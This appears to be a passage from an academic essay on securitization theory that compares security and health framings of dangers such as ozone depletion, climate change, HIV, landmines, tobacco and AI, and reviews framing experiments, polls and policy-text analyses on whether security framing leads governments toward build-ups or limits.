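Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with standing to speak presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do not respond strongly enough to remove or reduce the danger. Critics object that this definition already includes the inadequate response, which makes it true by definition that macrosecuritization failure leaves humanity in danger.

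Defenders of the theory can concede this and still argue that national securitization causes the failure. A case in which great powers thought only about their rivals and still removed the danger would count against that claim. The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes close, since the superpowers negotiated it largely for their own security and Sears counts it as a success.

The reply resolves the problem with the causal claim but not with the definition, which combines leaders' acceptance of the framing with a reduction in the danger. Leaders may accept that humanity is in danger but do too little about it, or reject the idea but reduce the danger for other reasons. The American and Russian arsenals, for example, shrank after the Cold War although neither government accepted abolition. A better test would record acceptance and reduction separately.

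Great-power consensus has a similar problem as an explanation. When the great powers sign a treaty against a danger, they are reaching a consensus by signing, so it is not surprising to find consensus in the successful cases. Sears's three conditions are more informative because a researcher can observe them before negotiations begin.

### Ozone and the arithmetic of skin cancer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. By the estimates of the time, losing one percent of the ozone layer would raise cases of common skin cancers by a few percent, so officials could estimate how many more people would get cancer if CFCs thinned the ozone layer.

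In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that uncontrolled use of CFCs would cause more than 150 million additional skin cancers and more than 3 million deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. Almost all of these cases lay in the future, which usually weakens a health argument, but doctors already knew how ultraviolet light affects skin and could use that knowledge to calculate the expected harm.

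The figures mattered even in the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation. The president's economic advisers weighed the cost of controls against the deaths they would prevent and found them worthwhile. Opponents' position weakened when newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favored hats and sunglasses over a treaty. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC use before the end of the century. Later amendments required them to phase out CFCs almost completely by 1996.

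Ozone fits the health side of the claim on all four outcome questions. The EPA and the State Department, not the Pentagon, ran American policy. Companies invested in substitutes, and no government stockpiled CFCs to match a rival. The protocol set binding limits on production and use. It has no military exemption, so the limits also applied to armed forces, which used one CFC to clean electronics and related gases called halons to put out fires in aircraft and tanks. However, armed forces have kept stocks of recycled halon for uses where they could not replace it.

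American companies also had commercial reasons to support international limits on CFCs. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, so American manufacturers wanted foreign competitors to face similar rules. DuPont, the largest producer, supported an international limit in 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes.

Scholars also disagree about which framing explains a success. Sears treats ozone as a successful appeal on behalf of humanity, while Marc Levy thought the response worked because people saw ozone depletion as a public-health and chemical hazard. Both descriptions fit, since diplomats spoke of protecting the planet and officials in Washington argued about cancer. Anyone who counts cases has to assign ozone to one framing, and there are so few successes that this choice can determine which framing looks more effective.

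### Climate change in four countries

Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann compared how politicians, officials and advocates framed climate change in the United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey. They sorted the language by what speakers said was at risk (a territory, individual people or the planet) and by whether speakers described an urgent danger or a long-term risk.

*Die Versicherheitlichung von Klimawandel*, a project summary for the German Research Foundation (DFG), compares the United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey. In the United States, most speakers described climate change as a danger to the nation's territory, and the main consequences were in the defense sector, which prepared for a warmer world. Germans spoke more of danger to individuals, many of them in poor countries, and this helped justify emissions cuts. Mexicans mostly described a risk to individuals,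 with less alarm, and also treated climate change as an ordinary environmental problem. Mexico adopted ambitious climate policies too. In Turkey, nobody successfully securitized climate change, and talk of rapid economic growth and energy security helped keep climate policy weak.

Von Lucke (2018), in *Overheated Security?*, studied the American case using bills, strategy documents and interviews. From 2007 on, defense think tanks presented climate change as a threat to national security. This framing reached conservatives who had ignored environmental groups, and senators of both parties sponsored legislation. A 2008 bill to cap emissions had "Climate Security" in its title, but no bill capping emissions passed both chambers of Congress.

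Congress required the Pentagon to include climate change in its main planning documents. The Navy set up a climate task force in 2009, and the CIA opened a center on climate and national security, which remained a separate office until 2012. By 2010 the Pentagon had spent $2.7 billion on energy efficiency.

According to von Lucke, part of the explanation is that the proposed remedy did not match the threat. Senators warned of storms that would flood naval bases, and the obvious response to that threat is to build sea walls. Some former skeptics accepted that the climate was changing but still doubted that people were causing it, so they supported preparations and opposed limits on emissions. Others suspected a trick. One person he interviewed said that "standing beside a soldier does not make an environmental bill security relevant". The recession, the Tea Party movement and the failure of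 the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen also worked against the bills.

Funding rules sometimes encouraged officials to call a risk a security threat. The Navy had to classify climate change as a threat to national security before it could spend funds on it, so officers who wanted to protect their ports had a reason to use the term whether or not they agreed with it.

The American case supports the prediction that security framing brings in the defense establishment, but the Pentagon built protection against the hazard and did not take over climate policy, which stayed mostly with the EPA. As for limits on the military, American negotiators at the 1997 climate conference in Kyoto secured an exemption for fuel used in multilateral military operations, and the United States never ratified the resulting treaty.

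Germany may have cut emissions for reasons unrelated to its language about climate change. The Greens entered its national government in 1998, and an ecological tax reform followed within months. An American party with a similar share of the vote would have won few seats or none. The choice of countries is another problem. IBEI's *The Securitisation of Climate Change* (2016), a seminar announcement for the study, describes the cases as two industrial countries and two emerging economies, with one climate leader and one laggard in each pair. Diez and his colleagues could compare rich and poor countries fairly, but they had chosen the countries partly by the outcome they wanted to explain.

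### HIV at the Security Council

In January 2000 the United Nations Security Council debated AIDS, the first time it had treated a disease as a danger to international peace. That July it passed Resolution 1308, warning that the epidemic could threaten stability and security if unchecked. The Council's practical requests were modest and mostly concerned peacekeepers, who might catch or spread the virus. It asked for better training and encouraged countries to offer their troops voluntary testing and counseling.

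In a 2006 article, *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?*, the political scientist Stefan Elbe set out the arguments for and against treating the epidemic as a security threat. He thought security language could raise awareness and money for an epidemic that many governments had neglected. But he warned that responsibility might move from community groups to armies and intelligence services, which could override the rights of people with HIV. Governments that help for their own security might stop when their interests change. They might also treat soldiers and elites first, because a state depends on them. Talk of a threat could also deepen the stigma that patients already faced. Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not resolve this dilemma, but that advocates who understood it could choose their words to reduce the dangers.

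American spending on AIDS abroad rose from a few hundred million dollars a year around 2000 to more than $6 billion a year by 2010, mostly through a program that President George W. Bush announced in January 2003. The State Department coordinated the program, and civilian health and aid agencies did most of the work. The Pentagon ran a small part of it, for foreign armed forces. The largest increase in spending came after AIDS was framed as a security threat, but that framing did not put the military in charge.

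But security framing may not have been the main cause. Bush presented the program to Congress as "a work of mercy", and evangelical churches had lobbied for it. Treatment had also become affordable. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year's supply of a drug combination for about $350, when the usual price in rich countries was more than $10,000.

Elbe's fear of coercion was reasonable, but governments had not needed security language to coerce people with HIV. In 1986, Cuba began confining people who tested positive to sanatoriums. The United States barred foreigners with the virus from 1987 until 2010, citing public health. There was no technology to limit in this case, and no army wanted HIV as a weapon. The case can therefore show how security framing affects who takes charge and who gets money, but not whether it makes a government acquire what it fears.

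### Weapons as a cause of injury

Anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons suit that question better because armies clearly want them. In each case, campaigners tried to replace the language of national defense with descriptions of what the weapon does to human bodies. Like a health framing, this humanitarian framing starts with the people exposed, and surgeons were among the first to use it. In the early 1990s, doctors with the International Committee of the Red Cross reported amputating the legs of farmers and children after wars had ended.

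Campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated three treaties in this way, with foreign ministries and charities taking the lead. Because the campaigners sought to restrict the weapons themselves, the treaties bind the armed forces of every country that joins.

| Treaty | In force since | What it bans | Military powers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1999 | Anti-personnel mines | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, both Koreas |
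| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2010 | Most weapons that scatter explosive bomblets | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, both Koreas |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2021 | All nuclear weapons | All nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member |

The mine treaty achieved the most. Its members, which include Britain, France and Germany, have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. It also seems to have influenced some countries that did not join. The United States refused to sign after other governments rejected an exception for Korea, but it had already stopped exporting these mines and has hardly used them since 1991.

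The campaigners evidently thought they had to dispute the weapon's military value as well as draw attention to its victims. In 1996 the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study of past wars written by a retired British brigadier and endorsed by a group of serving and former officers. It concluded that the mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome of a war. This makes the treaty weaker evidence for the power of humanitarian language, because many governments may have joined only after deciding they could do without mines.

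Nuclear weapons received similar treatment at three conferences on their humanitarian consequences in 2013 and 2014. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a ban, but none of them had nuclear weapons. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) attributes the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm partly to *ontological security*, a state's need for a stable sense of its own identity. If a government regards its arsenal as part of its standing in the world, evidence about burns and radiation sickness will not persuade it to disarm. Deterrence is a simpler explanation, since all nine nuclear-armed states believe their weapons protect them from attack.

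### Cigarettes, lead and decades of delay

Some of the deadliest products of the twentieth century were framed as health hazards almost from the start of public debate, yet escaped serious limits for decades. Studies in the United States and Britain linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General confirmed in 1964 that cigarettes cause the disease. Congress responded in 1965 by requiring a mild warning label and, for some years, preventing other authorities from requiring a stronger one. It banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television from 1971, but excluded tobacco from the main consumer-safety law of 1972 and the toxic-substances law of 1976.

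The Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but manufacturers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency lacked the authority. Congress granted that authority in 2009, forty-five years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, but forbade the agency to ban cigarettes altogether. Smoking still kills more than 400,000 Americans a year.

Tobacco met all the conditions of the health argument, including millions of identifiable victims, a measured relationship between dose and disease, and open courts. Cigarettes also had no military value, although the US armed forces included them in soldiers' rations until 1975. But the manufacturers had enough money to fund rival research and influence legislators from tobacco-growing states, and tens of millions of voters were addicted to tobacco.

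Lead in gasoline took even longer. In 1924 workers at an American refinery died of poisoning while making the lead additive, and at a conference the following year several doctors warned that exhaust fumes would harm the public. An official committee found no good reason to prohibit leaded gasoline, and the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. The additive had some military value because it helped Allied aircraft engines produce more power in the Second World War, but the main obstacle to a ban was that the alternatives would have been less profitable.

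Ozone differed from both because the chemicals that depleted it had few producers, and the most important ones could profit from the replacement. A health framing seems to lead quickly to limits when the affected industry can adapt, but may otherwise lead to decades of argument.

### How a false pattern could appear

Suppose a researcher examines 20 technologies, half of them militarily useful. Generals talk most about what they can use, so 8 of the useful technologies get a security framing and only 2 of the others do. In this invented example, governments build up 90 percent of the useful technologies and 10 percent of the rest, regardless of framing. The table gives the number of technologies in each group, followed by the number that governments would be expected to build up.

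| | Security framing | No security framing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Militarily useful | 8 (7.2 built up) | 2 (1.8 built up) |
| Not militarily useful | 2 (0.2 built up) | 8 (0.8 built up) |
| All | 10 (7.4 built up) | 10 (2.6 built up) |

The bottom row shows a build-up in 74 percent of the security-framed cases and 26 percent of the others. Military usefulness produced the whole difference, but a researcher who looked only at that row could mistake it for strong evidence that security language leads to build-ups. This is *confounding*, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

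Comparing only the useful technologies removes the apparent effect, because their build-up rate is 90 percent with or without a security framing. But only two of them had no security framing. If the framing did matter, and the build-up rate without it were only 50 percent, the expected number of build-ups among those two would fall from 1.8 to 1, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. Most of the real evidence has the same defect, because useful weapons without a security framing are rare.

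*Selection*, the way cases come to a researcher's attention, can create a false pattern too. Imagine another 20 technologies, 10 with a security framing and 10 with a health framing. Governments build up half of the first group and limit half of the second, so the claim fits only 10 of the 20. Suppose historians write about every case that fits, because it makes a clear story, but only one in five of the rest. They will publish 10 supporting cases and 2 contrary ones, and a careful reader of all 12 would conclude that the claim holds 83 percent of the time.

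Sears's list may have a version of this problem. It includes only dangers about which someone had already made a prominent appeal for humanity, so it leaves out technologies that governments restricted quietly or abandoned before anyone raised an alarm. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* makes the opposite criticism of the wider literature, that scholars have mostly neglected failed attempts at securitization.

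### Comparisons that hold military value roughly constant

In the United States, framing climate change as a health hazard produced a binding limit on emissions, while framing it as a security threat in the same years did not. Bills that invoked national security were failing in Congress when the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases counted as air pollutants under existing law. In 2009 the EPA formally found that these gases endangered public health and welfare, and that finding obliged it to set emission standards for new cars.

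This result depended heavily on the law, since the EPA could act on a health finding without a new vote in Congress, and no statute gave the Pentagon power over car exhaust. A framing may work mainly by letting an agency use powers it already has. The resulting limit was also easier to undo than a statute, and in 2025 the Trump administration moved to repeal the finding.

American and British forces both used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, but their governments later took different positions on the weapons. In May 2008 Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up Britain's remaining types, although the Ministry of Defence had wanted to keep some, and Britain joined the treaty banning them. The Pentagon called the weapons a military necessity and described the problem with them as unreliability. In July 2008 it announced that after 2018 it would use only types that left no more than 1 percent of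 their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017, and in 2023 the United States sent older types to Ukraine.

Britain and the United States had much the same weapons and had recently fought much the same war, so the difference in framing may well have mattered. But Britain could count on American firepower in a major war, while the United States had to plan for a conflict in Korea without a stronger ally. Even in this comparison, then, the weapons' military value to the two countries was only roughly equal.

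The framing of landmines changed back from a humanitarian issue to a national-security one. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland had all accepted the humanitarian case and joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic countries recommended leaving it because of the threat from Russia. All five countries had left by the end of February 2026, and Poland planned to manufacture mines again. These events closely match the claim about national-security framing, since they involved a named rival, a leading role for defense ministries and a build-up. However, the war in Ukraine had also shown how effectively minefields could stop an advancing army, so the governments had new information about mines as well as a different framing.

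The nuclear ban is the clearest case of a weapon being described in new language while its military value stayed the same. Campaigners used the approach that had worked against landmines and persuaded most of the world's governments, but no nuclear-armed state.

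## What experiments and surveys show about security and health messages

An experiment can separate the effect of framing from that of a technology's military value, which comparisons of historical cases can do only roughly. Researchers write messages about one danger that differ only in framing, then randomly assign each person to read one. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in politics, age and everything else. If people who read the security message then support a policy more than people who read the health message, the framing is the likely cause.

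A framing experiment can test whether an audience accepts a framing and wants the government to act on it, but not which agency would take charge or what it would build. Participants usually read one short text and answer questions minutes later, whereas real campaigns last for years and face opponents who respond. Most participants are also members of the public, whose agreement may not be what a government needs.

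### Climate change as a threat to the nation or to health

Researchers have compared the two framings most directly for climate change. In December 2010 a team gave each person in a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans one of three news articles of about 610 words. The articles had the same structure but emphasized risks to the environment, public health or national security. Participants clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry. The team had already sorted the participants into six groups by their views on climate change: Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive.

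Overall, the health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the security article did the reverse. The Doubtful and the Dismissive, who lean conservative, reacted most angrily to the security article, even though campaigners had expected the security argument to win conservatives over. The two sentences that angered them most were about national security, and one cited a Pentagon planning document. These readers may have felt that someone was using a cause they cared about to promote one they rejected, much like the American skeptics who suspected a trick when officers endorsed climate bills.

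The team measured emotions, which are hard to interpret. The Alarmed also reacted most angrily to the security article, but probably because of the damage it described. Only about 54 Dismissive participants read each article, so the results for that group are imprecise. The articles also proposed different remedies. Of those who read the health article, 57 percent felt hopeful about a sentence on redesigning cities for walking and cycling, and they may have liked the idea of safer streets more than the health framing.

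In a later experiment, *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016) measured support for policy among 1,591 Americans recruited online, a sample more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole. Each participant read one of ten invented news articles. Some articles argued for cutting emissions on grounds of national security or public health, and half of the ten included a short passage denying that climate change was real or serious.

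The security argument added 1.0 point, on a seven-point scale, to readers' belief that cutting emissions would help national security. The health argument added only 0.36 points to readers' belief that cuts would help public health, perhaps because more of them already believed it. But neither argument significantly raised support for cutting emissions, so people can accept a description of a risk without becoming more supportive of the measures it seems to justify.

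The denial passage, only 142 words long, did reduce support for cutting emissions. The published estimates put the drop at about 0.6 points among the most conservative readers and almost zero among the most liberal. An opponent's reply can therefore matter more than the original framing.

McCright and colleagues also review a 2011 British experiment by Lockwood that comes closer to the pattern the theory predicts, although it didn't involve military measures. Compared with an argument about climate change, an argument about energy security increased support for building more renewable energy but not for regulating energy efficiency.

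Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. They justified climate policy by its benefits to health, the economy or communities, or by its reduction of climate risk, but did not test a security message. The average effects were "very weak" and statistically insignificant, with no reliable effect among skeptics either. They suggest that most people have already heard so many arguments about climate change that one more makes little difference. They also suspect that many similar null results go unpublished, which would make framing look more powerful in the published studies than it is.

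### AI as a race with China

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment in which Oxford researchers tested messages about an arms race with China on 2,000 Americans, at a time when people had heard far fewer arguments about AI. All participants read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which both countries were investing billions of dollars in surveillance, autonomous weapons and other systems. One group read nothing more. A second read that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, along with a leaked official memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project. Two other groups read that the race could lead to catastrophic accidents. One group's warning ended with Elon Musk's comments on the risk of a third world war, and the other's with Stephen Hawking's comments on the danger to civilization and the good that AI could do.

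Participants then said whether they agreed that the US should invest more in military AI, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". They also said whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The percentages below are sums of the weighted answers in GovAI's *Appendix B*.

| Added message | Agree with more military investment | Disagree with more military investment | Agree with cooperation |
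|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 49 | 14 | 49 |
| Stay ahead of China | 48 | 17 | 46 |
| Risk of war (Musk) | 46 | 20 | 50 |
| Danger to humanity (Hawking) | 50 | 13 | 51 |

The call to stay ahead of China did not increase support for military investment. With about 500 people in each group, chance could shift the difference between two groups by roughly six points either way, so the researchers could have missed a small increase but probably not a large one.

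Only the message about the risk of war had a statistically significant effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but this appears to be a relative fall in the average score on a scale from −2 to 2. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points. The result is also fragile, because the Hawking message contained the same warning about accidents and had no such effect. The researchers tested three messages on two questions, and six independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

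Another weakness of the experiment as a test of security framing is that even the comparison group read about an arms race with China. All 2,000 participants had therefore received a national-security framing before any of them saw an added message. The results show that a stronger nationalist argument added little, but they do not show how people would have answered without any mention of China.

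### AI as a danger to humanity, children or the environment

Newer experiments have mostly tested other descriptions of AI. Hoes and Gilardi showed 10,800 people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public, though such talk could still distract governments.

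In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, frightening, hopeful and mixed messages about existential risk all increased support for regulating AI. The frightening message raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in development. The hopeful message increased support for regulation the most, partly by persuading readers that regulation could work. This suggests that a warning may need to include a believable remedy to build support for restrictions.

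Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came closest to comparing security and health messages about AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, then messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Mental health messages did worse, largely because one was unpopular, and messages about existential risk came last.

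This was a ranking exercise, so it shows which messages people found compelling, not whether reading one changed their views. A message can rank last and still increase support for regulation, as the experiment with 1,200 Americans suggests. The themes also don't correspond exactly to the two framings. A message about children may concern their health, their schooling or their friendships, and a message about weapons doesn't have to mention a rival country.

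Engagious's *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) offers a possible reason for the low ranking of existential risk. The firm ran focus groups and tests in which participants reacted to a script moment by moment. Its researchers had planned to move from everyday concerns about AI to catastrophic ones, but found they first needed a real example of harm to make catastrophe plausible. The health chain has a similar difficulty with dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

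Environmental framing can move opinion in either direction. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to adopt AI. Environmental framing can therefore increase support for a technology if people believe it will save energy or cut pollution. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) found in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* that people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as Pandora's box.

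No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read about AI as either a national-security matter or a health hazard and then compared their support for military spending and for limits on AI. Such an experiment would be cheap, and it would need a control group that read neither message.

### Choosing between safety rules and speed

The best-known poll on whether people would accept slower AI progress in exchange for safety comes from Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organization concerned with American technological competition. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall, 2025) reports that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9 percent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant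 fewer such rules. The options named neither China nor any other rival, so the question measured attitudes to slower development rather than to falling behind a competitor.

Gallup and its partner surveyed Americans again in 2026, and Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) emphasizes growth in AI use and self-reported knowledge. Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters that April, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, as Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). In a March 2025 survey, a majority also accepted stricter rules at the cost of making American companies less competitive, though most voters in that survey also wanted to keep the country's lead and slow China down.

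Americans can seem much keener on the AI race when they aren't asked what they would give up for it, as in these two surveys. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which used verbal categories, 43 percent called it extremely or very important.

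The options pollsters offer can also affect the answer. TIME reported on a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors a more cautious approach to AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. But the question defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so many people may have chosen it for national security reasons.

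In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked which policies people preferred for keeping a lead over China. Forty-five percent chose export controls and security requirements "to restrict China's ability to develop powerful AI quickly", 25 percent chose subsidies and less regulation at home, and 30 percent were unsure. People who accept that there is a race therefore do not necessarily favor building faster, but the more popular option mainly limits the rival, not the country's own programs.

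In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, more people saw Chinese leadership in AI as the greater risk to American safety than saw rapid development at home that way. The group concluded that fear of China can weaken support for restrictions, but only a minority of respondents favored rapid development.

Security framing can reduce support for rules even when a majority still favors them. In a hypothetical survey, 70 percent of people choose stricter rules when the question leaves China out, and 55 percent do when it includes a warning about China. A newspaper could truthfully report that most people want rules even if China pulls ahead, but the warning would have lowered support by 15 percentage points. Measuring that drop requires randomly assigning people to different versions of the question, whereas most polls ask everyone the same one. Survey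 respondents also give up nothing when they choose an option, and may change their minds when a rule delays a product they want or a rival announces a breakthrough.

One survey result suggests that a rival's actions matter to the public. Gallup found that support for American development of AI-enabled weapons depended on whether other countries developed them first. This fits the last link in the security chain, the rival's response, but respondents were considering a hypothetical case.

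### Whether the public is the audience that matters

Public responses to framing look too small to produce the claimed effect on their own. The call to stay ahead of China did not raise support for military AI, and health arguments for climate policy did little to raise support for emissions cuts. Some messages about AI did change support for regulation, but researchers measured those changes just after people had read the messages.

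The public also seems willing to accept both a build-up and limits. In the 2018 survey, about half of those who read no added message favored more military investment in AI, about half favored cooperation with China, and the two views were almost unrelated. When GovAI asked whom people trusted to develop AI in the public interest, 49 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military and 30 percent in the civilian government. A president would not have had to win over many opponents of a military program then, and probably would not have to win over many opponents of safety rules today. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found support for regulating AI highest in China, Britain and the United States, so people in both of the main rival countries favor rules.

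Officials can ignore these preferences because few voters treat AI as a priority. In a 2025 survey of five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that interest groups and political leaders largely decide policy on issues that voters consider low priorities. In some places voters can impose limits directly, as in local votes on data centers, but they do not set military budgets or write safety rules for AI companies.

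Officials use the rivalry with China to argue against rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz contrasting innovation to beat China with burdensome "European-style regulations". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts that in 2026 President Trump canceled an AI order hours before he was due to sign it and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. He issued a weaker version two weeks later. The public had not turned against safety rules in the meantime. His explanation may have been an excuse for a decision he made for other reasons, such as pressure from companies, but he evidently considered it a good enough reason to give.

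The relevant audience for AI policy therefore seems to be a small group of officials, legislators and advisers, like the "enabling audience" that some securitization scholars describe. Few experiments have tested such people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a rare experiment on a specialized audience, in which AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned passages. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which presents advanced AI as a contest with China, and another was a news article that did not mention existential risk. But the passages differed in author, style and subject as well as framing, and AI experts do not control budgets or agencies. An experiment on legislative staff or defense officials would test the security argument better than another survey of voters.

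## How policy texts and advocates frame AI risk

If a small group of officials, legislators and advisers decides AI policy, the texts they write and read should show how they frame AI. Researchers have studied such texts in the United States, China and the European Union. Advocates outside government have argued over which framing is safest, and some have used the language of emergency to call for a ban.

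### Threat and risk in 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 texts from government bodies, from technical organizations and experts, and from CNN and *The New York Times*. They searched department websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They used text-analysis software to attach 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "militarization", to passages. They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together.

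The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president, focused much more on militarization and much less on regulation in its report than President Biden did in his 2023 executive order on AI safety. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codings in the report and 1.60 percent in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. The commission also mentioned China 696 times.

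Across the 25 texts, writers tended to mention adversaries alongside military measures, and catastrophe alongside regulation. The table shows how many times each pair of codes appeared together.

| | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain the difference between government texts mainly by the institutions that wrote them. Defense and security bodies look for threats because that is their job, while civilian departments treat the same worries as routine administration. The threat-based documents also came mostly from Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Biden's, but the study had too few texts to separate the two explanations. Scientists treated humanity as the referent object in most of their statements.

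They conclude that governments should manage AI as a long-term risk and gradually bring it into ordinary policymaking. Biden's order required developers to report how they trained and tested their largest models, and drug makers and aircraft manufacturers already follow similar rules without any emergency. But they think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first.

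They think national-security framing can do good as well as harm, because it can produce positive linkage. A government that makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies also makes the models harder for terrorists to steal, and one that fears biological weapons may limit what models can do in biology. They expect the result to depend more on what a government fears and which measures it takes than on whom it wants to protect.

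### What counting codes cannot show

The study does not measure outcomes. To find out whether threat language leads to military spending, a researcher would have to record what governments did after each text and compare similar institutions that used different language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells base their preference for risk management on securitization theory and Sears's historical cases, and their counts neither support nor undermine it.

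The counts may also reflect a text's subject more than its writers' framing. The highest reported share of militarization codes, 43.7 percent, belongs to a briefing on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which gives legislators nonpartisan information. A briefing on that subject naturally describes what armed forces do with AI, and it can do so without recommending those uses. Congress had likewise given the national security commission its subject before the commissioners wrote anything.

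A code for "regulation" can cover both demands for rules and complaints about them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not report checking whether a second coder would have assigned the same codes. They also looked for documents about security and risk, so their percentages don't measure how common either framing is in American policy as a whole.

Counting words can also miss a rule's legal basis. Biden's order obtained the developers' reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, although the order otherwise looks like a model of risk politics.

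### Security language in China and Europe

Jinghan Zeng's 2021 article, *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, pays more attention to the audience. Zeng argues that China's central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. A long-standing anxiety about technological backwardness, concern for the regime's survival and rivalry with other great powers all encouraged this language. Zeng also thinks this language could undermine Beijing's goals for AI. Chinese calls for technological supremacy, for example, give foreign governments more reason to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

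A regime that fears for its survival may limit a technology as well as build it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, describes China's 2023 rules for generative AI. The government dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing, apparently to help its companies compete, but kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and a duty to uphold "core socialist values". Both decisions make sense as security policy if the Communist Party fears both falling behind the United States and what Chinese citizens might read in chatbots' answers.

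*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares official texts from China, the United States and the European Union between 2023 and 2025 by mapping which concepts appear near one another. All three governments talk about safety, risk and accountability, but they connect these words to different ideas, and their regulations still differ widely. European law, for instance, treats AI as something that can violate fundamental rights and sorts systems by risk before companies may sell them. Counting the word "safety" in the three sets of texts would therefore overstate how much the governments agree. Like the American study, the comparison describes language and does not test its effects.

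Security language may also fail to persuade people who work with AI if it does not match their experience. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) makes this argument about commercial AI and adds that security warnings will become more convincing if AI systems gain abilities that could decide a war. It would then again be hard to separate the effect of the framing from the effect of AI's military value.

### The dispute over "Situational Awareness"

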